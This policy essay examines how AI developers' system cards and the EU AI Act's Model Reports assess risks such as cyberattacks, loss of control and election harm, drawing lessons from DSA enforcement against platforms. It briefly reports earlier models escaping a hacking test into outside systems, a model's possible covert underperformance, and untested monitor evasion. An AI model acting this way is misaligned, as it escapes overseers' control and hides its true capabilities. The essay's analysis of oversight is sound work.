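Estimating the likelihood of an attack also requires knowing how many people might attempt it, what they could do without the model, and how often they would get past the safeguards. OpenAI has some evidence on the last of these. SecureBio sent Astra requests that it should refuse, and the version with safeguards refused 82.9% of them. It answered the rest, though SecureBio has noted in earlier tests that such answers vary a lot in how risky they are.

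Suppose an attacker needs useful answers to ten different requests, and each attempt has an independent 17.1% chance of getting through. If the attacker can try each request only once, the chance of getting all ten answers is about two in 100 million. If the attacker can try up to ten phrasings of each request, the chance is about 19%.

The same refusal rate can therefore accompany either a negligible or a serious risk. Real attempts are not independent. OpenAI bans accounts that keep asking, so it emphasises that an attacker would need repeated help over many steps. To turn the refusal rate into a likelihood, a developer would have to estimate how many attempts people get before a ban and how easily they can open new accounts.

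OpenAI is fairly specific about how severe cyberattacks could be. Its scenarios include malicious code that spreads by itself through a widely used system, and an intrusion into the international financial system that costs billions of dollars. But readers also need some idea of how likely these scenarios are.

#### From likelihood to acceptability

Even with a good estimate of likelihood, developers would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation on Astra, and the company's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. They based that decision on an internal report, which OpenAI only summarises in the card because some details could help attackers. The AI Office may therefore be able to check reasoning that the public can't see.

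Anthropic describes its overall judgement of alignment risk in words such as "low" and "very low". In February 2026, it argued that the risk of autonomous harmful actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". In June, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated that model's alignment risk as very low, "though higher than for previous Sonnet models". In July, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 referred back to a "very low" rating for the more capable Fable 5. In September, Anthropic rated the risk for Mythos 5.1 as "low".

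"Very low" evidently covers a range wide enough that the risk can rise and still be called "very low". "Low" and "very low" are also easy to mix up. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of an earlier card, which had described the alignment risk as "low" where the body used "very low". In August, the company changed "very low" to "low" to report greater risk.

Independent reviewers have criticized this last step, though they have covered only a few documents. The strongest evidence is METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which examines Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development was very low. METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion, though the conclusion could still be true. According to METR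 (2026), Anthropic gave it additional non-public material for the review. The AI Office could likewise receive far more than the public does and still find the argument inadequate.

The problem may get worse as models improve. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's next risk report, notes that Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low" but with less confidence. The model scored so close to the maximum on Anthropic's best tests that they could no longer show further progress. The rating therefore has to rely more on judgement.

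Google's Frontier Safety Framework is open to a similar criticism. A review of its April 2026 revision, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, finds that the document has improved overall but still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. The review covers standing rules, so it cannot show how well Google reports on any one model.

The companies have a reasonable defence, since nobody has enough experience of AI-assisted catastrophes to calculate their frequency. But a company could give a range and explain which assumptions move the estimate within it. It could also define its words, for example by saying how likely a catastrophe would have to be before "very low" became "low". Without something like this, the AI Office has little to check the final rating against, however closely it examines the tests.

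### Whether companies act on outside findings

Outside evaluations are meant to correct a company's view of its own product. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published at Harvard in November 2026, is the largest study of whether they do. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about advanced models.

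Most of these findings were not about serious hazards. The researchers identified 211 that concerned a particular model or developer and described what could be a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' criteria for a significant risk. The researchers then looked for a public response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. To count, a response had to be specific, proportionate to the risk, and explicitly linked to the finding.

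The researchers found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. They also found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, or 19%, and that only one of those cases involved binding action.

The 86% figure is based on public evidence, so it probably overstates how often companies did nothing. A company might fix a flaw without announcing it, or announce a fix without crediting whoever found the flaw. Security teams sometimes have good reasons to keep quiet. But even if companies had secretly fixed half of the 154 problems, the other 77, or 43% of all significant findings, would still have had no response.

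OpenAI's card, for example, describes AISI's findings on Astra in some detail, including the simulated attacks on outside software projects and the limits of the test. That part of the card does not mention any change made because of the findings, so it would not count as a response under the study's definition. The Code should help because it requires a provider to tell the AI Office whether outside evaluators influenced its decision, though it does not require the provider to fix the problems they find.

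Companies do react to their own failures. Before Astra's release, earlier OpenAI models had broken out of a hacking test and into outside systems, in what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI then isolated its test systems more strictly and introduced an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff can use it. It also paused internal work that did not meet the new rules. A risk report that leads to such changes does more than record compliance. But an incident prompted these changes, and outside evaluators are supposed to find problems before one happens.

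*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. (Casper is also an author of this paper.) According to the Astra card, Apollo had three days for its tests. AISI could not complete its more realistic tests of monitorability, in which the model acts on its own, so it made no claim about whether Astra evades monitors in practice. The Code requires "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify what that means.

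*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), written by a large group from universities, think tanks and companies, argues that outsiders have no reliable way to judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate, and that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. The figures in a system card may well be correct, but readers mostly have to trust the company.

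### Whether a legal duty thins the text

System cards began as a voluntary practice, so their current quality might not last under regulation. Lawyers may have more say over a document once a regulator can quote it, and if they do, the public may never get better cards than those from 2026.

The voluntary system also failed, however, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025 without a model card (Google's equivalent of a system card), although it had promised governments to publish such information. Fortune (2025) reported that a Google spokesperson had called the safety report "forthcoming", and that it still had not appeared a week later. A legal duty to publish is well suited to this kind of failure, because a missing document is easy to spot.

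California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, is an early test of a duty to disclose. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, reviews how the state should put the law into practice. It describes an arrangement similar to the EU's, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public authorities check their claims.

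A year after SB 53 passed, Singer and colleagues say California still has to decide how detailed companies' safety frameworks should be. They also think the state needs stronger evaluation bodies and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have already adopted similar approaches, but the means of checking companies' disclosures still seem to be under development. The first year therefore cannot show how companies will write once a state examines their disclosures closely. Singer and colleagues are well informed but have ties to the industry. One of the review's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

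Companies' statements about compliance suggest they are trying to fit the new duties around their existing work. Two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had explained how its safety, security and transparency work matches the Code. Anthropic has written a single Frontier Compliance Framework for both SB 53 and the Code. It still publishes system cards and risk reports under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules on catastrophic risk.

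Lawyers can control the wording of a separate compliance framework, which may leave the safety team freer to write candidly elsewhere. But a company could also do the legal minimum in the compliance documents and cut back the voluntary ones when money or time runs short.

Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from June 2026, ran to 319 pages. The September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has about 210, a third fewer. The Commission's powers to impose fines began between the two, but the second card is probably shorter because the new model was an update to the old one and because Anthropic had published a separate 186-page risk report in August, to which the card refers for part of its argument. The September card still has about 30 pages on catastrophic risks and nearly 50 on alignment.

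Length is a poor measure of substance, as the platforms showed with reports of more than 100 pages, so the content of Anthropic's August risk report is better evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reads these documents closely, had been sceptical about the reports but changed his mind. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he found that almost all of the 186 pages were meaningfully new and that Anthropic had disclosed alarming information it did not have to reveal. His assessment was conditional on the company not silently leaving out the worst.

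In its risk report, Anthropic disclosed that it had taken eleven months to notice a gap in one of its classifiers, the automated filters that catch dangerous requests. It revised an earlier rating of chemical and biological risk as a result. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company also revealed an internal model that it did not plan to release and that was apparently more powerful than Mythos. A regulator or plaintiff could use the classifier gap against Anthropic, and the company disclosed it less than two weeks after the Commission's enforcement powers began. A few weeks later, OpenAI admitted that it would probably miss covert underperformance by Astra.

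These disclosures are hard to reconcile with the idea that legal risk quickly leads companies to leave specific information out of their reports, but it could still do so more slowly. As far as is publicly known, the Commission has not yet fined a model provider or used a system card as evidence against one, so the companies' lawyers have had little reason to change their advice. Companies' reaction to the first such case will be more informative than the first month of enforcement.

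Public reports could also become less detailed while the confidential versions improve. Both companies already withhold some material. Anthropic redacted its August report before publishing it, and OpenAI describes its account of Astra's safeguards as a public summary of a longer internal report. If providers put their best evidence only in Model Reports, outsiders would see shorter, vaguer system cards and might conclude that the forecast had come true, while the AI Office, which receives the Model Reports, would have the opposite impression.

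## Risks that have no established test

In their September 2026 system cards, OpenAI and Anthropic were most precise about dangers they know how to test, such as hacking and help with biological weapons. Model Reports could follow the same pattern, with measurements for some risks and general text for others. The forecast would then be only partly right about each report. How likely this is depends on which tests exist and which risks the Code requires providers to assess.

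### Two routes into a Model Report

Under the *Code of Practice*, a provider arrives at its risks by two routes. The first is a fixed list of four that every provider must include:

- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear*: the model makes an attack or accident with such materials easier or more damaging.
- *Loss of control*: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
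- *Cyber offence*: the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale, for example against critical infrastructure.
- *Harmful manipulation*: the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

In the second route, the provider searches for risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code gives examples, including discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to the environment or to democratic processes, and sexual images of children. The provider then keeps only the risks that meet the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, including its requirement that the risk be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

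Providers must treat a risk that passes this filter almost the same way as the four risks, from developing scenarios to deciding whether it is acceptable. But only the four always need measurable tiers. For any other risk, a provider may use "other appropriate systemic risk acceptance criteria" if tiers are unsuitable. For instance, it might count a privacy risk as acceptable if a panel of its own experts finds the safeguards adequate, which would leave the AI Office with no figure to check.

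A risk that fails the filter gets far less attention. The provider must describe in the Model Report how it searched for risks of the five types, but the later steps apply only to the risks it found. A provider could therefore write that it had reviewed the literature on discrimination, consulted experts and concluded that the risk was not systemic. The AI Office could ask for the reasoning, because the Code also requires any information needed to understand the results. If it didn't ask, the report might only describe the procedure for assessing that risk.

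### The dispute over the list

The list was most contentious in March 2025, when the drafters published their third version. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) point out in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* that the drafters had changed the label on the second group of risks from "additional" to "optional" and moved discrimination into it from the compulsory list. Two of the three belonged to the working group on the Code, and Caroli had helped to write the AI Act as a parliamentary adviser.

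That month, eight of the Act's negotiators wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of digital policy. They included Brando Benifei, who had steered the law through the European Parliament, and Carme Artigas, who had represented the Council's presidency. They protested that providers could now choose whether to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy. They said the legislators had never intended this, and asked Virkkunen to reject the Code if necessary.

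The negotiators made a legal argument that a model's capabilities or reach determine whether its provider has the extra duties, but not which risks the provider must then assess. They said the drafters had confused these two questions. They compared this with the DSA, under which a platform qualifies because of its size and must then examine every group of risks in the law. A platform can't skip gender-based violence just because small websites have the same problem. By analogy, they argued, a provider whose model is in the strictest class should have to assess all the risks the AI Act mentions.

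The wording of the AI Act weakens this analogy. Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, a condition the DSA lacks, so the drafters did not invent the filter. The negotiators had a stronger argument in Recital 110, which explains the Act's notion of systemic risk and mentions discrimination and harm to privacy. Legislators would probably not have given these examples if providers could ignore them. The DSA is also a discouraging precedent for the quality of reports, since it requires platforms to assess risks to fundamental rights, yet ECNL found that platforms paid these rights too little attention.

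The drafters had practical reasons too. They argued that other laws dealt better with these risks. According to *EU's General Purpose AI Code*, a commentary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, they also thought companies building products on a model should be responsible for rights violations, because the model's developer can't know all its uses.

*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), an analysis by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, shows how much this division of labour would leave out. Many products built on a powerful model are not high-risk systems under the AI Act, so the Act's main protections for fundamental rights don't apply to them. Even the maker of a high-risk system must address only the risks it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by giving users adequate information. A firm selling recruitment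 software can test whether its product favours certain applicants, but it usually can't retrain the underlying model. The DSA covers a model only when it is part of a very large platform or search engine.

CDT also noted that, under the third draft, external assessors had to examine only the risks the provider had identified and did not have to look for any it had missed. The final Code has the same limit, so an outside evaluator may assess the risk of cyberattacks thoroughly without anyone asking why the provider left out discrimination.

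The final Code of July 2025 was a compromise. It still left fundamental rights off the fixed list, but it dropped the "optional" label and made the wider search part of every assessment. In IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*, Benifei said the negotiators had secured important provisions on fundamental rights. The human rights organisation WITNESS called the text "a significant step" in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*. The disagreement is now mainly about how seriously providers will search, and the drafters favour a narrow search. When they published the final text, they urged the Commission to clarify that it would enforce the duties only for risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities".

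### Which risks pass the filter

Much therefore depends on the word "specific". In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards find three possible meanings for it.

Under the strictest reading, a type of harm must be unique to the most advanced models to count as a systemic risk. This would exclude almost everything, including cyberattacks, because older models can also help attackers. Under the loosest reading, the harm only has to come from something advanced models can do, such as writing text, even if weaker models can do it too. Under the middle reading, advanced models must make the harm considerably more likely or more severe. Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open rule but conclude that the middle reading prevails, partly because the Commission's guidelines treat high-impact capabilities as particular to the most advanced models.

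They then apply the definition to three risks outside the four. The table summarises their conclusions and adds one thing a provider could measure for each risk.

| Risk | Do advanced models make it worse? | Systemic under the AI Act? | A possible measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | The evidence on bias is mixed, but people use these models more widely | Yes | How answers change when only a name or dialect changes |
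| Hallucinations, or false statements presented as fact | Error rates fall, but the remaining errors may be more convincing | Doubtful | The error rate on questions with known answers |
| Environmental harm | Yes, because larger models and longer reasoning consume more energy | Yes | Energy and water use |

The filter can give odd results for hallucinations. In one comparison that the paper cites, GPT-3.5 produced false information 40% of the time and the more advanced GPT-4 29% of the time. Both models are now old, but the decline matters because a model that misinforms millions of people could escape this part of the assessment if its predecessors were worse.

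The last column of the table shows that the four risks are not the only measurable ones. Researchers can measure some forms of discrimination quite easily. CDT cites a study in which larger models understood African American English better but were also more prejudiced against its speakers. Energy use is even easier to measure, and the obstacle seems to be a lack of disclosure more than a lack of methods. In October 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, closed an inquiry into the energy consumption of general-purpose models. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026), she pressed the Commission on the subject when closing the inquiry.

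Anthropic's inconclusive result on manipulation and Astra's awareness of being tested suggest that two of the Code's four risks, manipulation and loss of control, are hard to test. Developers' reports could therefore be concrete about weapons and hacking but general about these two.

### A cyberattack and an election

A test of hacking ability has a clear result, because the attack either works or it doesn't. OpenAI's testers could see when Astra had broken into a browser. They can also repeat the test on many targets, and remove the safeguards to measure how much difference they make.

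A substantive paragraph on cyberattacks would give the test results and explain what an attacker would still have to do without the model's help, as in the example of the model that completed 54 of 100 tasks. The provider may have only a rough idea of how many attacks will follow, but the AI Office would know what the provider had measured and what it had assumed.

There is no established test for a model's effects on an election. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, contrasts the fairly tangible danger of AI in medical equipment with threats to democracy and fundamental rights, which are "more abstract, diffuse and difficult to quantify". Palumbo's work on vague values suggests that a provider must also decide what counts as damage. For example, a model might persuade people with false claims, give them the wrong polling date, or slowly replace the newspapers they used to read.

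Answering even the simplest of these questions takes a very large experiment. Suppose a provider wants to know whether conversations with its model can shift votes by one percentage point, which could decide a close race. It randomly assigns volunteers to use the model or not, then compares how they vote. If support is evenly divided beforehand, the provider needs about 39,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a shift of half a point, it needs four times as many. The study would still cover only volunteers, and would leave out the rival campaigns, friends and news reports that influence voters in a real election.

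The Code divides election risks between its two routes. Deliberate campaigns to manipulate voters fall under the fixed list, whose definition of harmful manipulation mentions democratic processes. EPD's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) welcomes that reference but notes that the rules for general-purpose models don't explicitly address the use of AI to influence elections. The definition concerns "strategic distortion", so it doesn't cover accidental harm, such as wrong information about how to vote. Developers would have to identify that harm through the wider search, and it might not pass the filter, since better models make fewer mistakes.

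Yet a provider could be quite specific about accidental harm. Suppose it expects two million people in one country to ask its chatbot how to vote in the month before an election. It asks the model 1,000 typical questions, in all the languages spoken there, and checks the answers against the official rules. The model gets 40 wrong, or 4%, which suggests roughly 80,000 wrong answers if each person asks once. The provider then makes the model consult the electoral authority's website before it answers. Errors fall to 5 in 1,000, or about 10,000 wrong answers.

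The report could add that most of the remaining errors concern postal voting, that the provider doesn't know how many people would miss their chance to vote because of them, and that it will check a sample of real conversations every day during the campaign. Such a report would give the size of one problem, the effect of one safeguard and the limits of the evidence, though it wouldn't measure the health of democracy.

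In a boilerplate report, the provider would write that it takes election integrity seriously, works with experts and directs users to reliable sources. These statements could all be true whether the model gave 10,000 wrong answers or 80,000.

Even a conscientious provider could not detect some effects before release, because they appear only when many people use the model over a long time. Providers can watch for these effects after release, when the Code requires monitoring. At a meeting of the Code's signatories on 17 July 2026, the AI Office discussed how data on real-world use could complement pre-release tests, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Providers must also tell the AI Office within 15 days of learning that their model has led to a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. This duty applies even if the Model Report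 never mentioned the risk, so incidents could reveal risks that the provider's original search missed.

### What companies measure outside the four

The two system cards from September 2026 contain some results on other risks. For example, OpenAI reported how often Astra leaked data, which is relevant to privacy. These figures are more informative than most of what platforms have written about rights, partly because they show that one safeguard did not reduce the leaks. OpenAI also published scores for the model's answers about health.

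These figures fall far short of an assessment of systemic risk. To turn a leak rate into a risk to privacy across the EU, OpenAI would have to estimate how many people's data the model handles, how sensitive the data are and what happens after a leak. It would also need a limit above which it would change or delay the product. The main risk ratings in both cards all fall under the Code's four headings. Even the ratings on automated AI research fall under loss of control, which includes models that create or improve other models.

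The companies may have written more about other risks in their confidential Model Reports. On the public evidence, they test for some of these risks but don't use the results to decide whether the risks are acceptable.

### Two readings of a short list

The Code's narrow list of risks may be one reason to expect good reports. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms had to cover everything from illegal goods to the tone of public debate, and they often filled their reports with descriptions of policies. A provider that concentrates on four risks can test each one properly, and an official can compare the results with those of other companies. If the Code required full assessments of twenty risks, providers would probably write a lot that nobody could check, so it may be better to omit some risks than to have providers pretend to assess them.

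Critics argue that the Code covers the hardest subjects only in general terms or not at all. Hacker and colleagues doubt that providers and the AI Office will in practice consider discrimination, hallucinations and the environment, because the Code focuses so clearly on the four risks it specifies. Companies also have little reason to develop tests for risks that they can leave out of their assessments. Tests of whether models can help with biological weapons improved because developers and governments worked on them. If no one has to measure a model's effect on voters, companies could keep using the lack of a good test as an excuse not to measure it.

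The first reading is persuasive for slow, diffuse effects such as a decline in public trust, which even a well-funded provider could only guess at. It is much weaker for discrimination, privacy and wrong voting information. Providers can test these now, but the four risks cover them only in part, so the Code's filter seems to matter more here than any difficulty in measuring them.

A split outcome would also be easy to mistake for success. A Model Report with four excellent chapters would contain hardly any boilerplate, because it would have no chapters on the risks the provider left out. To judge such a report fairly, the AI Office would have to read the few paragraphs on the provider's search for risks as critically as the test results, and ask what evidence the provider had for excluding a risk that the Code lists as an example.

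## Few providers and an early supervisor

A provider may never have to explain why it left discrimination or wrong voting information out of its Model Report unless someone at the AI Office asks. Defenders of the Code have reason to expect that someone will, because the Office supervises only a few companies and began talking to them before it could fine them. Both reasons can be checked against the DSA, under which the Commission also supervised a small group of firms and contacted them early.

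### Counting the firms

In April 2023 the Commission designated 17 very large platforms and two search engines, according to a history of the DSA by PPC Land, a marketing news site. Only 13 organisations run these 19 services. Google has five (YouTube, Search, Maps, Play and Shopping), Meta and Microsoft have two each, and ten others, including Amazon, TikTok and the foundation behind Wikipedia, have one each.

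There seems to be no official public count of the companies that have a model in the AI Act's strictest class. The Code's drafters assumed 5 to 15. The Code has 24 signatories, but some have no model powerful enough for the safety chapter, and Meta has not signed. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission questioned more than 30 AI companies about copyright in August 2026. However, the copyright rules also apply to less capable general-purpose models.

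If the true number is around ten, the AI Office has about three fewer firms to supervise than the DSA team started with, and that difference is too small to explain much.

The AI Office would also have more to read than the number of firms suggests. A platform assesses each service once a year, and any feature that needs a separate assessment before launch. Anthropic published four system cards between June and September 2026. If ten providers each released four models a year, and each model needed its own report, the AI Office would receive 40 new Model Reports annually. It would also receive updates, at least every six months for the most capable models. Much of the text would carry over from one model to the next, but officials would still have to find what had changed.

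The AI Office has one advantage because the companies it supervises resemble each other. The first 19 services designated under the Digital Services Act included a fashion shop, a hotel booking site, a map and an encyclopedia, so learning to judge Zalando's report did little to prepare an official to judge TikTok's. AI providers sell similar products and must all assess the same four risks. An official who has seen one good test of how much a model helps with cyberattacks knows what to ask the next company for.

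### Leverage and comparison

Officials who watch a few firms for years can recognise a recycled paragraph and ask to speak to the engineer who ran a test. But each firm also matters more to them. Shoppers who lost access to one marketplace could buy a phone charger from another. A European software company whose product runs on a leading AI model would have to rebuild and retest it if the Commission took that model off the market. The AI Office's strongest penalty would therefore hurt many of the provider's customers, as the provider's lawyers know. Companies can also choose to keep a model out of the EU. In 2024 Meta withheld a multimodal version of Llama, citing unpredictable regulation.

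The Commission also has diplomatic aims. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* report that Brussels is renewing its push for a global AI pact but has so far failed to win over President Trump. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner pursuing that pact through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, is also responsible for enforcing the AI Act against American companies. She might be reluctant to enforce it strictly while seeking American support for the pact. So far there is no public evidence that she has held back, and the companies that have received the most formal questions, OpenAI and Anthropic, are among the most powerful in the field.

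Comparing firms is a more immediate problem. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the first safety requests did not go to every provider because the Commission was already in close dialogue with some of them. This is a sensible use of time, but it means that some companies answered a formal list of questions while others explained themselves in meetings. An official who wants to know which provider gives outside evaluators the least access needs all of them to answer the same question.

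In a small group, a few companies can also set the standard for everyone. Suppose only two of six providers report how well their safeguards hold up against skilled attackers. The AI Office could cite those two as proof that providers can obtain this information. The other four could reply that leaving it out is normal practice, and the Code's definition of best practice would partly support them.

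Outsiders can't help with this comparison because they don't see the Model Reports. Liberties and EPD could rate five companies on the same scale because the law required the platforms to publish their reports. The AI Office will have to rely on its own staff to compare the Model Reports if it wants to benefit from having few firms.

### When the Commission began to punish poor assessments

Reviewers have based their criticism of the platforms almost entirely on reports written when no company had paid a fine for a poor risk assessment. The Commission issued its first DSA fine, €120 million against X, in December 2025. PPC Land explains that the fine concerned transparency: a misleading verification badge, an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstacles for researchers.

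The European Commission then fined Temu, an online marketplace, €200 million on 28 May 2026 for the risk assessment itself. Virkkunen commented that risk assessments "are not box‐ticking exercises". *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) gives three reasons for the fine, all similar to complaints that reviewers had made about other platforms. Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service, seriously underestimated how often customers come across illegal products, and failed to properly assess how its recommender systems and influencer promotions could spread these products.

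The Commission could prove that Temu had underestimated the risk because it made its own estimate instead of relying on Temu's documents. An independent testing organisation bought products on the site for the Commission. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many of the baby toys contained too much of some chemical or had parts that could come off and suffocate a child. Data from customs and market surveillance authorities supported these findings.

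Two months later the Commission fined AliExpress, another marketplace, €550 million. The European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports both poor assessment and ineffective mitigation. The Commission drew on AliExpress's risk reports for 2023 and 2024, according to *La Comisión multa a AliExpress con 550 millones de euros*, a notice from CDE Almería, an EU documentation centre in Spain. AliExpress had made commitments that settled other parts of the case, but not its assessment and mitigation of illegal products.

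The AliExpress case should make readers of risk reports more careful. Sekwenz and colleagues had given the company credit for checking samples of product listings every week in several languages. The Commission, which also had the company's replies to its questions, linked the failures to inadequate staffing, the effect of recommender and advertising systems, and flaws in measurement, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AliExpress handed €550 million DSA fine* (2026). The weekly samples may have been sound and the flaws elsewhere, but a well-described method was not enough to show that AliExpress knew the size of its problem. The company called the decision disproportionate and said it was reviewing its options, according to *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (Jahangir, 2026).

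#### Open cases against Meta and TikTok

The cases against social networks are at an earlier stage. The Commission has issued preliminary findings, which set out its accusations and let the company reply before any decision.

On 3 December 2026 the European Commission accused Meta of not properly assessing how severe and how probable scam advertisements are on Facebook and Instagram. It said Meta had not sufficiently examined scammers' recurring tactics, such as AI-generated videos of public figures who seem to have grown rich from an investment. The Commission adds in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) that the risk "remained largely unchanged" over the company's first four annual reports, and that the evidence suggests Meta failed to learn from experience. The reviewers had little evidence on whether reports improve from year to year. This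 finding supports their suspicion more firmly, although it concerns one risk at one company and Meta has yet to answer it.

TikTok has faced several sets of findings in 2026. In February the Commission objected to addictive features such as infinite scroll. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that a TikTok spokesperson called those findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". In November the Commission turned to "rabbit holes", in which the app's main feed shows a user more and more videos on a theme such as sadness or body image. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* covers TikTok's assessment of this risk and its measures against it. Martin (2026) reported in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials accepted TikTok had identified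 some of the problems in its own reports but found that it had not properly analysed them.

*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines what is missing from the risk analysis in TikTok's 2025 report. TikTok discusses repeated exposure to similar videos, which it calls "Concentrated Content". But it gives this risk and several others, including extended use and social comparison, a single combined score, medium-high before mitigation and medium afterwards. Readers can't tell from that score how likely a rabbit hole is, or whether it is worse for minors.

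TikTok also supports its lower score, a medium rating, with evidence about the wrong videos. Its main measure spaces out similar videos that break no rules but could harm someone who watches many of them. The evidence it cites is the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola points out that removals don't show whether a user still gets a fifth permitted video on the same theme. TikTok also doesn't disclose how much repetition it allows. An AI provider could make the same mistake by citing the number of accounts it banned as evidence that its model refuses dangerous requests.

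#### Why the marketplaces came first

The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok in February 2024 and against Meta that spring, months before it opened the Temu case in October, but it finished the Temu case first. The simplest explanation is that testing a charger is much easier than establishing how a video feed affects a teenager's mood.

Politics may also have played a part. In a report, a US House of Representatives committee accused the EU of using the DSA to press platforms into removing lawful speech, and a large fine on Meta would worsen that dispute. But the owner's nationality can't be the whole explanation, because TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, is Chinese, like the owners of Temu and AliExpress, and TikTok's cases are still open.

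The marketplace cases suggest that the Commission will challenge an AI developer's report most confidently where it can test the product itself. It can have someone try to break into a computer network with a model's help, but it has no comparable test for whether a model harms an election. Enforcement could therefore widen the gap between well-documented risks and vaguely described ones, because providers would have more reason to document hacking risks thoroughly than risks to democracy.

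### Two timetables

The table compares the main steps under each law, with the time since the first assessments were due or the duty began.

| Step | DSA | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Duty begins | Late August 2023, for the first 19 services | 2 August 2025, for new models |
| Formal requests for information | By November 2023, after about ten weeks | 24 August 2026, after nearly 13 months |
| Formal proceedings over a possible breach | By February 2024, after about six months | Expected in December 2026 or January 2027, after 16 or 17 months |
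| First fine of any kind | December 2025, after 27 months | None so far |
| First fine for a poor risk assessment | May 2026, after 33 months | None so far |

By this measure, the Commission acted faster with the platforms than it has with AI developers. AliExpress had received a formal request by 6 November 2023, and officials had the first assessments at least a year before they were published. The platforms' reports were still poor, and the second set, published in November 2025, was not much better. Early contact with a supervisor is evidently not enough to produce good reports.

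The AI Office had less choice about its pace, since the law gave it no enforcement powers in the first year. Its more serious problem may be how long it takes to decide a case once it is opened. The Commission took almost 19 months with Temu. If it opens a case against an AI provider in December 2026 and works at the same speed, it will decide in about July 2028. By then a provider that updates its report every six months will have sent three more versions, and the model in question may no longer be on sale.

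AI developers have a warning that the platforms lacked. When TikTok and Google wrote the reports that critics have faulted, no company had been fined for a vague assessment. Since then, the Commission has fined two companies a total of €750 million over their risk assessments, in one case partly for using general information about the sector. Compliance lawyers who read the Temu decision will see that boilerplate is also a legal risk. This weakens the forecast more than the number of firms does, because the platforms' first reports show how companies write when they expect no penalty for vagueness.

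The warning is limited, partly because the AI Act's maximum fine for model providers is half the DSA's as a share of turnover. According to PPC Land, the Commission treated the DSA's novelty as a mitigating circumstance when it set AliExpress's fine, and AI providers can reasonably hope for the same leniency because the AI Act is even newer. They can also argue that a decision about unsafe toys gives little guidance on how to estimate the risk of a cyberattack.

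### What the AI Office has asked about

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm acts as the EU representative of AI providers, saw the first year from the companies' side and describes the supervision as "very cooperative". In his view, the formal requests of 24 August 2026 show what the Office thinks providers should have done with that time. They should have checked whether their models fall under the rules, drafted the documents, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. An official can tick off each of these without judging a single risk estimate. (His firm sells compliance services, so he has some interest in making the requests sound demanding, but he would hardly gain by making them sound procedural.)

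The additional safety questions went further. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission asked how companies protect their models from theft by people or AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. The question about recommendations is well chosen, because the Belfer Center's researchers found no public response to most of the significant risks that outside evaluators had reported. But as Virkkunen described them, the questions are all about safeguards and working practices, and none covers how large a company thinks a risk is or why it considers the risk acceptable.

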